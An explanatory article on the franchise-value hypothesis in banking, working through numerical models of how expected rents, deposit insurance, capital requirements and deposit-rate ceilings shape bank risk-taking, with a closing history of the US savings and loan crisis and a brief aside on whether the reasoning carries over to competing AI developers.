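# The franchise-value hypothesis: do monopoly profits make firms more careful?

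## What the franchise-value hypothesis claims

The franchise-value hypothesis is the idea, from the economics of banking, that a firm expecting good profits for years to come will avoid risks that could put it out of business, because failure would cost it those profits. It implies that competition, which economists usually welcome because it lowers prices, may also make firms reckless. Early statements of the idea include Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, and Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. Keeley offered it as an explanation for the troubles of American banks in the 1980s. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco restated it after the bank failures of 2023, in the FRBSF Economic Letter *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024).

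The hypothesis claims that less competition raises a firm's expected rents, meaning profits beyond what it needs to keep going. Higher expected rents give the owners more to lose if the firm fails, so they take less risk. New competition reduces these rents, so failure costs the owners less, and gambles that used to look foolish start to look attractive. Each step in this argument could be false even if the others are true.

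The hypothesis is not a general defence of monopoly. Klausner (1991), in *An Economic Analysis of Bank Regulatory Reform*, credits the protection of American banks from competition with part of their stability between 1933 and 1980, but he also says it harmed the public because banks spent wastefully and lent to the wrong borrowers.

### A firm that earns 10 a year

Suppose a firm has 200 of equipment, all paid for by its owners, who could earn 10 percent a year on their money elsewhere. The firm earns 30 a year after wages, materials and other running costs. The owners need 20 of that to match what their 200 would have earned elsewhere. The remaining 10 is rent, which is profit above what it takes to keep the capital in the business. Rent usually exists because something limits competition. An accountant would report the full 30 as profit, so a firm can report a profit and earn no rent.

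At a discount rate of 10 percent, a rent of 10 received in a year is worth 9.09 today, the next year's 10 is worth 8.26, and the endless series of yearly rents is worth 10 ÷ 0.10 = 100. That 100 is the firm's franchise value, the present value of the future rents that the owners lose if the firm fails or the authorities close it. Writers on banking also call it "charter value", after the official licence a bank needs to operate. A buyer would pay 300 for this firm, which is the 200 it would cost to replace its equipment plus the franchise value of 100.

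Now suppose the firm could save 8, once, by skipping a safety check, but doing so would create a 10 percent chance of an accident that closes the firm for good and leaves the equipment intact. The owners could still sell the equipment for 200, so they risk only the franchise value of 100. A 10 percent chance of losing it costs them 10 on average, which is more than the 8 they would save, so they keep the check. If a rival then moves in and the rent drops to 5 a year, the franchise value falls to 50 and the expected cost of the accident to 5. Skipping the check now pays, even though the owners are no greedier and the accident is no more likely.

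The definition counts only what the owners lose, which may be less than everything the firm would have earned. If the authorities closed a bank, sold its business to another bank and paid the owners a fair price, the owners would have little to fear from closure. Klausner notes that under American law, the agency that winds up failed banks is not allowed to profit from doing so, and would in principle owe the shareholders whatever the franchise sold for beyond the bank's losses. In practice, he adds, shareholders of failed banks never receive such a payment.

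So far the owners have borne every loss themselves. Now suppose they put in only 50 of the 200 and borrowed the other 150, also at 10 percent, so the rent is still 10. If the assets shrink to 80, the firm can repay only 80 of the 150 it owes. The owners lose their 50, and the lenders lose 70 because the law does not let them pursue the owners' houses and savings. This rule, under which owners can lose no more than they put in, is called limited liability. It can lead to moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Owners considering a venture that might lose 120 will count only 50 of that loss.

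Lenders know this, and ordinarily protect themselves by charging risky firms more interest and writing loan terms that forbid certain gambles. If they do this well, the owners pay for the risks they take. Banks are different because most of their lenders are depositors, many of whom have no reason to take these precautions.

### Why a flat premium rewards risk

They have no reason to bother because of deposit insurance. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, promises to repay depositors if their bank fails, up to a limit that was $250,000 in September 2026 (Wack, 2026, *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*). This protects small savers and prevents runs, in which depositors who fear for their money all withdraw at once and bring down a bank that might have survived. But a fully insured depositor does not care what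 the bank does with the money, so a reckless bank can borrow from the public at close to the interest rate on a riskless loan.

An insurer could restore the discipline by charging risky banks more. For decades the FDIC instead charged every bank the same rate regardless of risk. Klausner reports that in 1991 the rate was 23 cents a year per $100 of domestic deposits. The United States began basing premiums on a bank's risk group in 1993, and Shoukry writes in *Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard* that the reason was to curb moral hazard. The hypothesis took shape under the flat premium, which shows the problem most clearly.

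Economists describe the owners' benefit from this arrangement as a put option, the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. Such a right is valuable when the thing might lose value. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, applied option pricing theory to deposit insurance, and McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, estimated what the insurance is worth. In Klausner's illustration, a bank has $1,000 of assets and $900 of deposits. If the assets fall to $700, the owners walk away, having lost $100. The insurer must still pay the depositors $900, so it loses $200. In effect, the owners have sold the insurer assets worth $700 for $900.

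The option gains value as the bank takes more risk. Suppose the $1,000 of assets will end the year at either $900 or $1,100, with even chances. The owners keep whatever exceeds $900, so they expect $100, and the insurer expects to pay nothing. If the bank swaps into assets that will end at $700 or $1,300, again with even chances, the average is still $1,000, but the owners now expect half of $400, or $200, and the insurer expects to lose $100. The swap moves $100 of expected value from the insurer to the owners, while the bank's premium, at 23 cents per $100 of deposits, stays at $2.07.

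In McCulloch's model, owners abandon the bank whenever its assets are worth less than its liabilities. He notes in passing that this ignores the value of the bank's charter and customer relationships, which is the starting point of the franchise-value hypothesis. Klausner shows the difference this value makes with a bank that has $100 of net worth and a choice of three strategies, each with an even chance of success. The strategy names in the table are added here for convenience, and the table omits the premium because a flat premium costs the same under all three.

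| Strategy | If it succeeds | If it fails | Expected value, all parties together | Expected value to owners | To owners with $100 of franchise value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | +$100 | −$50 | +$25 | +$25 | +$25 |
| Risky | +$200 | −$200 | $0 | +$50 | $0 |
| Reckless | +$200 | −$500 | −$150 | +$50 | $0 |

Without franchise value, the owners prefer either gamble to the cautious strategy, even though the reckless one destroys $150 on average. With $100 of franchise value, they have an even chance of losing it in either gamble, so they prefer the cautious strategy. They become cautious only when franchise value passes $50, so a bank with $40 of it would still gamble. Klausner compares the effect to that of an insurance deductible, which makes people more careful the more of a loss they have to pay themselves.

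The table also shows that the owners are indifferent between the risky and the reckless strategy, both with and without franchise value. Once a loss is big enough to close the bank, they don't care whether the insurer has to pay another $100 or another $400. Fear of losing the franchise makes owners care about the chance of failure but gives them no reason to care how much damage a failure does. Jokipii (2009) calls charter value a bank's private cost of failure, which doesn't include the insurer's losses.

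### Number of firms, concentration and market power

The first step in the argument is from competition to rents, but people use "competition" to refer to several things, including the number of firms and concentration, which is the share of a market that its largest firms hold. Market power, the ability to hold price above cost, matters most for rents. Economists often measure it with the Lerner index, which is the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) as a share of price.

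These measures can move in opposite directions. Imagine a hundred equal towns with one bank each. Every bank charges 10 percent on loans that cost it 6 percent to supply. Nationally there are a hundred banks, and the five largest hold 5 percent of the market, which sounds like fierce competition. But no borrower has a choice of bank, and the Lerner index is (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Then a wave of mergers leaves two national banks, each with a branch in every town. The number of firms has collapsed and concentration is as good as total. Yet every borrower can now play one bank off against the other, and if that pushes the loan rate down to 7 percent, the Lerner index drops to about 0.14. (It need not. Two banks that quietly agree not to undercut each other could go on charging 10.)

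American banking looked something like the hundred towns. Klausner counts about 12,000 commercial banks in the United States in 1991, against 65 in Canada, eight of them very large. But from the 1930s to the 1970s, regulators rationed new bank charters and state and federal laws kept banks inside narrow territories, so a bank could have its town nearly to itself despite the thousands of others in the country. From the late 1970s, banks could lose market power even if no new banks opened, because money market funds, investment funds that offer something close to a bank deposit, began to draw savers away.

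Rents can also come from sources other than market power. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, distinguish franchise value that comes from a protected market from franchise value that a particular bank has because it is better run than its rivals or knows its borrowers better. A better-run bank can earn rents in a crowded market, and may even gain when barriers fall, since it can then take business from badly managed rivals. Thomson (1987), writing about savings and loan associations (lenders that specialised in home mortgages), lists both monopoly rent and the deposit guarantee among several sources of charter value. So a careful owner may be partly protecting the same subsidy that tempts other owners to gamble.

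Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, points out that rents are zero under perfect competition, so the threat to close a failed bank has no effect on how it behaves. In his model, the bank's market power over its depositors is the gap between the riskless interest rate and the lower rate it pays them. Researchers who test the hypothesis by counting banks or adding up the market shares of the largest ones assume that these measures stand in for that kind of gap.

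### Something to lose, money to spend, a prize to win

Even where competition lowers rents, it does not necessarily lower care, because rents can affect care in more than one way. The hypothesis is that firms are more careful when they have rents to lose. Firms can also spend rents on precautions. And rents that no firm holds yet may tempt firms to take risks to win them.

Demsetz and colleagues' article illustrates the hypothesis with an invented bank, FirstRisk, which has little capital and almost no franchise value. It lends to a high-tech start-up because repayment would bring large profits and default would cost the owners next to nothing. At this stage, the prospect of profits encourages the bank to take risks. The start-up then becomes the leader of its industry, and lending to it becomes a dependable source of profit. Because FirstRisk now has something to lose, its owners probably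 give up risky lending. They also have "both the incentive and the ability" to raise the bank's capital relative to its assets. The incentive comes from the franchise value, while the ability depends on having the money.

The expected rents in this chain can include both rents a firm already has and rents it hopes to win. The two can affect its caution in opposite ways. If the franchise is worth 100, a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of closing the firm that owns it has an expected cost of 10. For an outsider with nothing of its own at stake, a shortcut that raises its chance of winning the franchise from 50 to 60 percent has an expected gain of 10. Doubling the rent doubles both amounts, making the incumbent more careful and the outsider more willing to cut corners. A policy that makes an industry more profitable could therefore have both effects, and which is larger depends on how much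 of the rent firms already own.

Having money to spend is the weakest of the three reasons for care. A firm that can borrow on fair terms does not need rents to pay for a precaution worth more than it costs. A firm short of cash may need them, so a fall in its profits could mean less testing or fewer inspections even if its owners' wishes had not changed. But having cash does not in itself give a firm a reason to spend it on safety rather than on dividends or expansion.

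### Why people now ask this about AI developers

A few companies are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and a common worry is that each will skimp on safety for fear that another will get there first. If the banking argument applied to AI, fewer rivals or richer developers would mean more care, which would be a reason to tolerate concentration in the industry. It is not obvious that the argument applies. Examiners can at least estimate the risk of a bank's assets, and if the bank's choices go badly enough, the authorities close it and the owners lose the franchise. Spending on AI safety includes testing models before release, guarding them against theft and researching how to keep them under control. Some of that spending protects the company's own future profits or improves the product, but some of it mainly protects other people. A developer whose system does serious harm also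 may not go out of business.

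## How the fear of losing future profits restrains a bank

Klausner assumed the $100 franchise value in his three strategies, and the earliest models did much the same. Marcus showed that a bank with a valuable charter might go to either extreme, avoiding risk to protect the charter or seeking it to exploit deposit insurance. But Suarez points out that both Marcus and Keeley modeled a single period and took the charter's value as given. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), instead model a bank that operates year after year, so its franchise value depends on its own profit margin.

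### The no-gambling condition

Each year the bank takes in deposits, promises interest on them, and puts the money into either a prudent asset or a gamble. The prudent asset has a riskless return. The gamble has a lower expected return but pays more if it succeeds. If it fails, the bank cannot repay its depositors, the insurer makes up the difference, and the regulator permanently revokes the bank's charter. The regulator checks the bank's balance sheet at the end of the year but cannot see which asset the bank chooses at the start.

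Suppose a bank has 100 of deposits, pays 3 percent on them, and has put in no money of its own. The prudent asset returns 7 percent, so the owners keep 4. The gamble returns 10 percent with probability 0.8 and loses 20 percent otherwise, for an average return of 4 percent. If it succeeds, the owners keep 7. If it fails, the bank has 80 with which to repay 103, the deposit insurer pays the other 23, and the owners lose nothing this year. Their expected profit from gambling is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, which is 1.6 more than they would earn from the prudent asset, even though the gamble has a lower average return.

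What they put at risk is the franchise. Assume the owners value 1 due next year at 0.9 today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. A prudent bank that will earn 4 every year has a franchise worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 when next year begins, or 36 today. Gambling brings a 0.2 chance of losing it, for an expected loss of 7.2. That is far more than 1.6, so the bank stays prudent. Hellmann and colleagues call the general rule the no-gambling condition:

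one-year gain from gambling ≤ discount factor × chance of failure × franchise value

Now let competition push up the interest that the bank has to pay. All the amounts below are per 100 of deposits.

| Deposit rate | Yearly profit if prudent | Expected profit from gambling | One-year gain from gambling | Franchise value next year | Expected franchise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 40 | 7.2 |
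| 5% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 5.8% | 1.2 | 3.36 | 2.16 | 12 | 2.16 |
| 6.5% | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5 | 0.9 |

The bank switches from prudence to gambling when the deposit rate rises above 5.8 percent. Each extra point of deposit interest adds 0.2 to the gain from gambling, because a gambler pays the extra interest only when the gamble succeeds. It also reduces the expected franchise loss by 1.8, because it lowers profit in every future year. Bizzotto's (2016) lecture notes, *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, give the switching rate as (1 − δ)(α − θγ) ÷ (1 − θ) + δα, where δ is the discount factor, α the prudent return, γ the gamble's return when it succeeds and θ the probability that it does. With the numbers above, that is 0.1 × (7 − 8) ÷ 0.2 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.8.

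The result depends heavily on how patient the bank is. With a discount factor of 0.5, the switching rate drops to 1 percent, so the bank would gamble even at a comfortable deposit rate of 3 percent. A manager who expects to leave in a year or two might be this impatient even if the shareholders are not.

The restraint also depends on the owners expecting to keep the rents. Suppose the owners of the bank that pays 3 percent this year learn that new rivals will force the rate up to 6.5 percent from next year. The bank is still highly profitable this year, but the franchise it could lose is worth only 5. The expected loss from gambling is 0.9 and the gain this year is still 1.6, so the bank gambles.

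### What competition does to deposit rates

In the model, competition means that depositors move readily between banks. A bank deciding whether to pay a little more interest weighs the new deposits it would attract against the extra cost on those it already has. For banks in this example to settle at 3 percent, paying another tenth of a point must bring in only about 2.5 percent more deposits, and for them to settle at 5.8 percent, it must bring in about 8 percent more. If depositors are more mobile than that, no equilibrium exists in which every bank is prudent.

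Financial liberalisation, the lifting of restrictions on what banks may charge and do, often gives banks better gambles as well as more competition. Hellmann and colleagues note that the reforms in East Asia before the crisis of the late 1990s let in more foreign banks and also opened up property lending and derivatives. Better gambles lower the switching rate even if competition has not changed. If the successful gamble in the example paid 12 percent instead of 10, its average return would be 5.6 percent, still worse than the prudent 7, but the bank would switch at 5 percent. The loss of franchise value therefore can't be blamed for what happened after such a reform until the new gambles have been ruled out as the cause.

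Competition can also lead banks to pay excessive deposit rates when they have no franchise to lose. Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, model two banks that compete for deposits only once. They assume that a bank's failure causes social harm that the bank does not bear, such as disruption to the payment system or panic about similar banks. If this harm is large and rivalry is intense, the banks pay more interest than is good for society, even when deposits are uninsured. If deposits are insured at a flat premium, rates are excessive even when failures cause no social harm. Premiums that match each bank's risk reduce both deposit rates and failures, though rates may still be too high. They conclude that capping deposit rates can be enough if depositors can see how risky each bank's portfolio is. If depositors cannot, regulators may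 also need to restrict what banks invest in.

Arping's *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (2014) places Allen and Gale's *Competition and Financial Stability* (2004) in the same line of work. In this work, a bank that pays higher interest has more to repay, so it gains more by leaving some of its losses to others. In the running example, this is why each extra point of interest adds 0.2 to the gain from gambling. This effect alone does not determine whether the bank in the example gambles, because a bank with no future profits to lose would gamble even if it paid no interest.

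### Whether the authorities really close the bank

Both the 7.2 and the 0.9 rest on the assumption that the owners always lose their franchise when a gamble fails. If they keep it half the time because the regulator is slow or lenient, the expected loss halves, and the bank in the example starts gambling at 4.8 percent instead of 5.8. Hellmann and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the regulator has perfect information at the end of each year. In practice, regulators have left insolvent banks open, and owners with nothing left to lose may keep making bad bets in the hope that one will save them, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

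Suarez studied closure rules in a model in which a bank has a local monopoly and chooses how risky its assets will be. The average return is the same whatever it chooses. He finds that the bank takes no risk if its franchise is worth more than some critical amount, and otherwise takes as much as the regulator allows. Small changes in market power, interest rates or regulation may therefore build up for years without any visible effect, until one more makes the bank switch from one extreme to the other. (Likewise, the bank in the table makes exactly the same loans at 5.7 percent as at 3 percent.) Higher interest rates bring the switch to maximum risk closer because they make future profits worth less today. Suarez adds that looser limits on risk can raise the value of a bank's shares as it switches, so a regulator who relied on the share price could mistake the switch for good news. An industry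 of many banks would change more gradually, since they would not all reach the critical point together.

He then changes one detail of the closure rule, letting the owners of an insolvent bank keep the charter if they pay in the shortfall. The authorities avoid the cost of closing the bank when the owners pay, but the owners pay only when the charter is worth more than the shortfall. Failure therefore costs them the shortfall or the charter, whichever is less. Since risk does not reduce the average return in this model, owners lose nothing on average by covering moderate losses themselves, and they gain by leaving the largest losses to the insurer. Unless market power is high enough relative to the interest rate, the bank takes all the risk it can, however strict its capital requirement.

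This does not apply to every gamble. In the example with a deposit rate of 3 percent, a failed gamble leaves a shortfall of 23, which owners would pay to keep a franchise worth 36. They lose less from failure than before, but they now bear all the losses from an investment that is worse on average, so they still choose the prudent asset. Suarez's warning applies most strongly to risks that look as profitable as the safe alternative.

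A bank that the authorities consider too big to fail may have larger rents than any other bank, but the threat to take them away is not credible, so in Suarez's model these rents do not make it more careful. By his account, the authorities could still make the owners lose the franchise without closing the bank. They could take it over, pay the shareholders only for its net worth excluding intangible assets such as the franchise, and sell the business to new owners.

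### Why a capital requirement can backfire

Regulators usually rely on capital requirements, which force owners to put their own money into the bank, on the reasoning that owners who share the losses will gamble less. Hellmann and colleagues agree that this happens, but they point to an effect in the opposite direction. Shareholders want a higher return on their money than the bank earns on prudent assets, so the requirement costs the bank money each year and reduces its franchise value. (If capital cost nothing extra, the economists argue, banks would readily hold plenty of it and regulators would have no problem to solve.)

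Suppose the regulator requires 10 of capital for every 100 of deposits. Invested prudently, the owners' 10 grows to 10.7. In the gamble it grows to 11 with probability 0.8 and is otherwise lost, for an average of 8.8. The requirement therefore cuts the gain from gambling by 1.9. If shareholders demand a 12 percent return, capital earning 7 percent costs the bank 0.5 a year, which reduces the expected franchise loss by 0.9. This is less than 1.9, so the requirement helps on balance, and the switching rate rises from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. If shareholders demand 20 percent, the yearly cost is 1.3 and the expected franchise loss falls by 2.34, which is more than 1.9. The switching rate then drops to about 5.6 percent, so the bank gambles sooner than it would with no capital.

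The break-even return on capital in this example is about 17.6 percent, which is high. It is lower when owners are more patient, because they care more about the future profits that the requirement takes away. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is 12 percent. Hellmann and colleagues add that a strict requirement makes banks compete for a limited supply of shareholders' money, which raises the cost of capital and makes the problem worse.

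Capital requirements also work by lowering deposit rates. Because capital makes each deposit more expensive to take in, banks bid less for deposits, which restores some of their margin. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that a regulator who wants lower deposit rates could simply limit them. In the example, a ceiling of 5.8 percent would be enough to keep the bank prudent without any capital. They prove that a capital requirement combined with a deposit-rate control can always improve on a capital requirement alone, leaving banks better off and depositors no worse off.

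The proof depends on the temptation to take customers from rivals. If every bank pays 5.8 percent and is prudent, one of them could offer slightly more, attract new deposits, and gamble with them. Each 100 of new deposits would earn it 1.2 this year if it stayed prudent, but 3.36 on average if it gambled. So a market in which banks set their own rates will not stay at 5.8 percent. Limiting the number of banks also raises franchise value, but it leaves every bank free to outbid its rivals and gamble, which is why the authors prefer the ceiling. They add that if entry is cheap, new banks will keep entering until the rents are gone. The bank in the example stays prudent only if its franchise is worth at least 12 per 100 of deposits, so entry would have to cost a new bank at least that much. The government could charge a licence fee to make up any shortfall.

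A ceiling on deposit rates can work even if it is above the rate that prudent banks pay. Suppose they pay 5 percent, and each extra point of interest would raise a bank's deposits by about 65 percent. A prudent bank is then worth 20 per 100 of its present deposits. A gambler would do best to offer 8 percent, more than prudent assets earn, and would attract about four and a half times as many deposits. Allowing for the risk of closure each year, that strategy is worth about 25.6, so a bank would choose to gamble. With a ceiling of 5.8 percent, gambling is worth at most about 17.9, so a bank would stay prudent. The ceiling never affects a prudent bank, which pays only 5 percent. Hellmann and colleagues suggest limits on how fast banks may grow for the same reason, but admit that these would also hold back banks that are growing because they are good.

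They acknowledge that ceilings have had problems in practice, and they would tie any ceiling to the yield on government debt. Under the American ceiling, Regulation Q, banks competed with free toasters, extra branches and advertising, which used up some of the extra profits the ceiling was protecting. The limit was also a fixed number, so when inflation rose above it after the oil shock of 1973, depositors lost money in real terms and moved their savings elsewhere. Tying the ceiling to the yield on government debt deals with inflation, but a regulator would still have to guess how far above that yield prudent banks need to pay.

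### When thin margins make a bank careful

Arping thinks a practising banker would find much of this puzzling, because the banker would expect a bank to be more careful when its margins shrink and to be able to take more risk when its profits are large. Hellmann and colleagues' model cannot capture this because its gamble fails one time in five whatever the bank earns. In reality, a bank with thin margins fails after smaller losses. Arping therefore lets the bank's returns take any value over a range. The banker chooses how carefully to monitor the loans, which is costly but makes low returns less likely.

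Suppose that a bank has covered most of what it owes with safe assets and needs only 2 from its risky loans to repay depositors. The loans will pay anything from 0 to 200, with every amount equally likely, so the bank fails 1 percent of the time. Closer monitoring would raise the top of the range to 250 and cut the chance of failure to 0.8 percent. If the franchise is worth 120, monitoring reduces the expected loss from failure by 0.2 percent of 120, or 0.24. Suppose competition then raises deposit rates, so that the bank needs 4 from its loans and the franchise is worth only 100. The chance of failure is 2 percent without the extra monitoring and 1.6 percent with it, so monitoring now reduces the expected loss by 0.4 percent of 100, or 0.40. Monitoring protects more value than before, even though the franchise is worth less, because it now lowers the chance of failure by twice as much. If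 the monitoring costs the owners 0.3 more than it brings them in other ways, they will do it only after competition increases.

The bank has become more prudent, but it now fails 1.6 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Arping proves that in his model competition may raise or lower the banker's care, but for a given amount of capital it always makes failure more likely. The extra care is a response to the increased danger, so if it removed all of that danger, the banker would have no reason to take it. The banker's intuition is most reliable for banks with little debt relative to their assets, like the one above. A heavily indebted bank may respond to competition as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts. Banks choose their own risks in Arping's model, and the effect of competition can differ in models where the borrowers choose.

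Arping also considers how much capital banks choose to hold, building on Marcus's observation that strong banks protect their charters while weak ones exploit deposit insurance. In Arping's model, a profitable bank holds more capital than required to protect its franchise, while a bank under heavy competition holds as little as it can. Competition therefore also weakens banks by discouraging them from holding extra capital. But a bank that must hold a lot of capital has that capital to lose, so if the requirement becomes strict enough, the bank may choose to hold even more. Arping mostly assumes that capital costs shareholders no more than the riskless interest rate, which removes much of the yearly cost that made the requirement backfire in Hellmann and colleagues' model.

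Arping warns that when a bank's loans become safer after new rivals arrive, a regulator cannot infer that the bank is safer too. Researchers face the same problem, because a study of loan quality could find that competition makes banks more careful while a study of the same banks' failures finds that it makes them more fragile.

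## American banks and the savings and loan crisis

Flat-rate deposit insurance had rewarded risk since the 1930s, yet the system seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. Because the incentive to take risks had existed throughout, it could not explain the change by itself. Keeley argued that franchise value had kept banks from acting on that incentive, and that this value had shrunk. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, trace the decline to the 1960s and 1970s, when money market funds, finance companies and looser banking laws cut into the profits that regulation had protected.

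### Keeley's test

Keeley used data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks). Balance sheets don't list the value of a charter, so he inferred it from share prices using Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value. Suppose a bank has assets with a book value of 100 and owes 94. If its shares are worth 6, q is 1, and investors see no value beyond what is on the books. If the shares are worth 10, q is (94 + 10) ÷ 100 = 1.04, and the extra 4 is an estimate of franchise value. Keeley took a high q as a sign of market power.

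Keeley found that banks with a high q held more capital relative to their assets. They also paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit. These certificates exceed the insurance limit, so their holders can lose money if the bank fails, and they demand more interest from a bank that looks risky. Keeley also found that banks had a lower q after states relaxed their limits on where a bank could open branches, which let rivals into markets that a few local banks had shared.

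Keeley's result for capital is weaker than it sounds because, as Flannery and Rangan (2004) note in *What Caused the Bank Capital Build-up of the 1990s?*, Keeley measured capital by the market value of the shares. A high q therefore raises the capital ratio even if the owners have done nothing to make the bank safer. In the example above, the second bank's ratio is 9.6 percent (10 ÷ 104) instead of 6 percent, though its owners have put in no more money than the first bank's. The deposit rates are better evidence because depositors set them. Flannery and Rangan also write that, through the late 1980s, creditors of large banks that failed often escaped serious losses, so some depositors may not have worried much about risk. That would make a link between q and deposit rates harder to find, but Keeley still found one.

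### How the thrifts lost their capital

The trouble was worst at savings and loan associations, also called thrifts. In 1980, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held $604 billion of assets, mostly home mortgages. These mortgages paid a fixed rate for many years, while depositors could withdraw their money at short notice. When market interest rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay more for deposits but earned no more on their old mortgages. In the FDIC's illustration, an 8 percent mortgage of $100,000 might then be worth only $80,000, while the thrift would still owe its depositors the full amount they had deposited.

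From 1980 to 1982, 118 thrifts failed, compared with 143 in the previous 45 years. Most of the insolvent ones stayed open, as the table shows. Insolvent here means that a thrift's debts exceeded its assets, excluding goodwill and other intangibles. The last column gives the reserves of the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured thrifts as the FDIC insured banks.

| Year | Industry net income ($bn) | Insolvent thrifts | Assets of insolvent thrifts ($bn) | FSLIC reserves ($bn) |
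|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.8 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | −4.1 | 415 | 220.0 | 6.3 |
| 1984 | 1.0 | 695 | 360.2 | 5.6 |
| 1986 | 0.1 | 672 | 343.1 | −6.3 |
| 1988 | −13.4 | 508 | 297.3 | −75.0 |

By the end of 1982, insolvent thrifts held about a third of the industry's assets. They had mostly made the home loans that the government wanted, so reckless lending was not the cause. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The FSLIC had a quarter of that, and the Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell.

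The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts and ran the FSLIC, left insolvent thrifts open and made their books look better. It cut the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. It also changed the accounting for mergers. Suppose a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one that had $100,000 of deposits and a $100,000 mortgage now worth only $80,000. The healthy thrift could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years, at $500 a year, while counting the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. The merger would add $1,500 a year to reported profit for a decade, although neither thrift had earned anything more.

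### New powers and new owners

Congress meanwhile tried to help thrifts return to profit. A 1980 law began to phase out the ceilings on deposit rates, raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and gave federally chartered thrifts more freedom to finance land purchases and construction. A 1982 law removed the limit on how much a thrift could lend relative to a property's value, so it could lend a developer the full appraised value. California, Florida and Texas gave the thrifts they chartered even more freedom. Supervision did not keep up. Examiners at the Bank Board earned less than those at the banking agencies, and in the district that included Texas the number of examinations fell by a third after the regional office moved to Dallas in 1983.

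Thrift ownership also changed. In 1980 four-fifths of insured thrifts were mutuals, which have no shareholders to profit from a gamble. A thrift that issued shares needed at least 400 shareholders, none with more than 10 percent. The Bank Board dropped that rule in 1982, and property developers and other newcomers bought thrifts or started them. Regulators chartered nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986. By 1986, thrifts with shareholders held 64 percent of the industry's assets.

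From 1982 to 1985 thrift assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as bank assets. Home loans and other mortgages fell from 78 percent of thrift assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Some thrifts bought casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC blames most of the later failures on risky loans to property developers. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years, then failed in 1984.

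Falling oil prices and a less generous tax law brought down the Texas property market in 1986, and the FSLIC became insolvent the same year. Congress gave it too little money in 1987 and abolished it in 1989, creating an agency called the Resolution Trust Corporation to finish the job. Between 1986 and 1995 the two agencies closed or otherwise dealt with 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion of assets, as Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, report. The FDIC's history put the cost at just over $160 billion. Curry and Shibut, with figures to the end of 1999, estimated $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry paid the rest. (Estimates as high as $500 billion were also in circulation. Curry and Shibut explain that adding decades of interest on the money borrowed for the clean-up can double or triple the total.)

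The $25 billion estimate for early 1983 is not quite comparable, because it is in earlier dollars and rests on a rough assumption about how far the thrifts' liabilities exceeded their assets. But even at 8 percent annual interest, it would have grown to only about $43 billion by 1990. Delay must have been expensive, though the property crash would have cost something anyway.

### Three explanations for the risk-taking

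Thrifts may have taken more risk after 1982 because their franchises had lost value, because they were already insolvent, or because some owners wanted to take the money out. The first explanation is Keeley's, applied to thrifts. Even a thrift that still had capital could fail the no-gambling condition if its future profits had shrunk. If this explanation is right, risk should have risen at solvent thrifts in crowded markets, and by less at those with no local competitors.

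Thrifts can be expected to gamble for resurrection only when their capital is gone or nearly gone, however many competitors they have. If a thrift that owes 100 and has assets of 98 closes now, its owners get nothing. If it instead puts the 98 into a development that is equally likely to be worth 118 or 70, the average outcome is 94, a loss of 4. But the owners keep 18 if the development succeeds and get nothing if it fails, so the gamble is worth 9 to them.

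In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) describe owners who can profit even if their thrift fails. Suppose a thrift is worth 5 to its owner, but lax accounting rules let him pay himself 6. He takes the 6 and lets the thrift fail. He no longer cares whether its loans are repaid, so he has no reason to check them. Signs of looting would include large dividends and salaries at failing thrifts, and loans that could not have paid off even in a boom.

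The loans thrifts made to developers suited both looters and gamblers. In an example from the FDIC, a developer asks for $1 million for two years at 12 percent interest, with a 4 percent fee. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee out of the loan. It can report the fee as income immediately, and the developer owes no payments for two years, so the loan cannot become delinquent in that time. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, such fees accounted for nearly all the reported profit in 1983 and 1984. These profits helped gamblers stay open and gave looters something to pay out. The FDIC says that there are many notorious cases of owners who drained cash through dividends and salaries, but that most thrifts were not riddled with fraud. Looting was probably part of the crisis but not the main cause.

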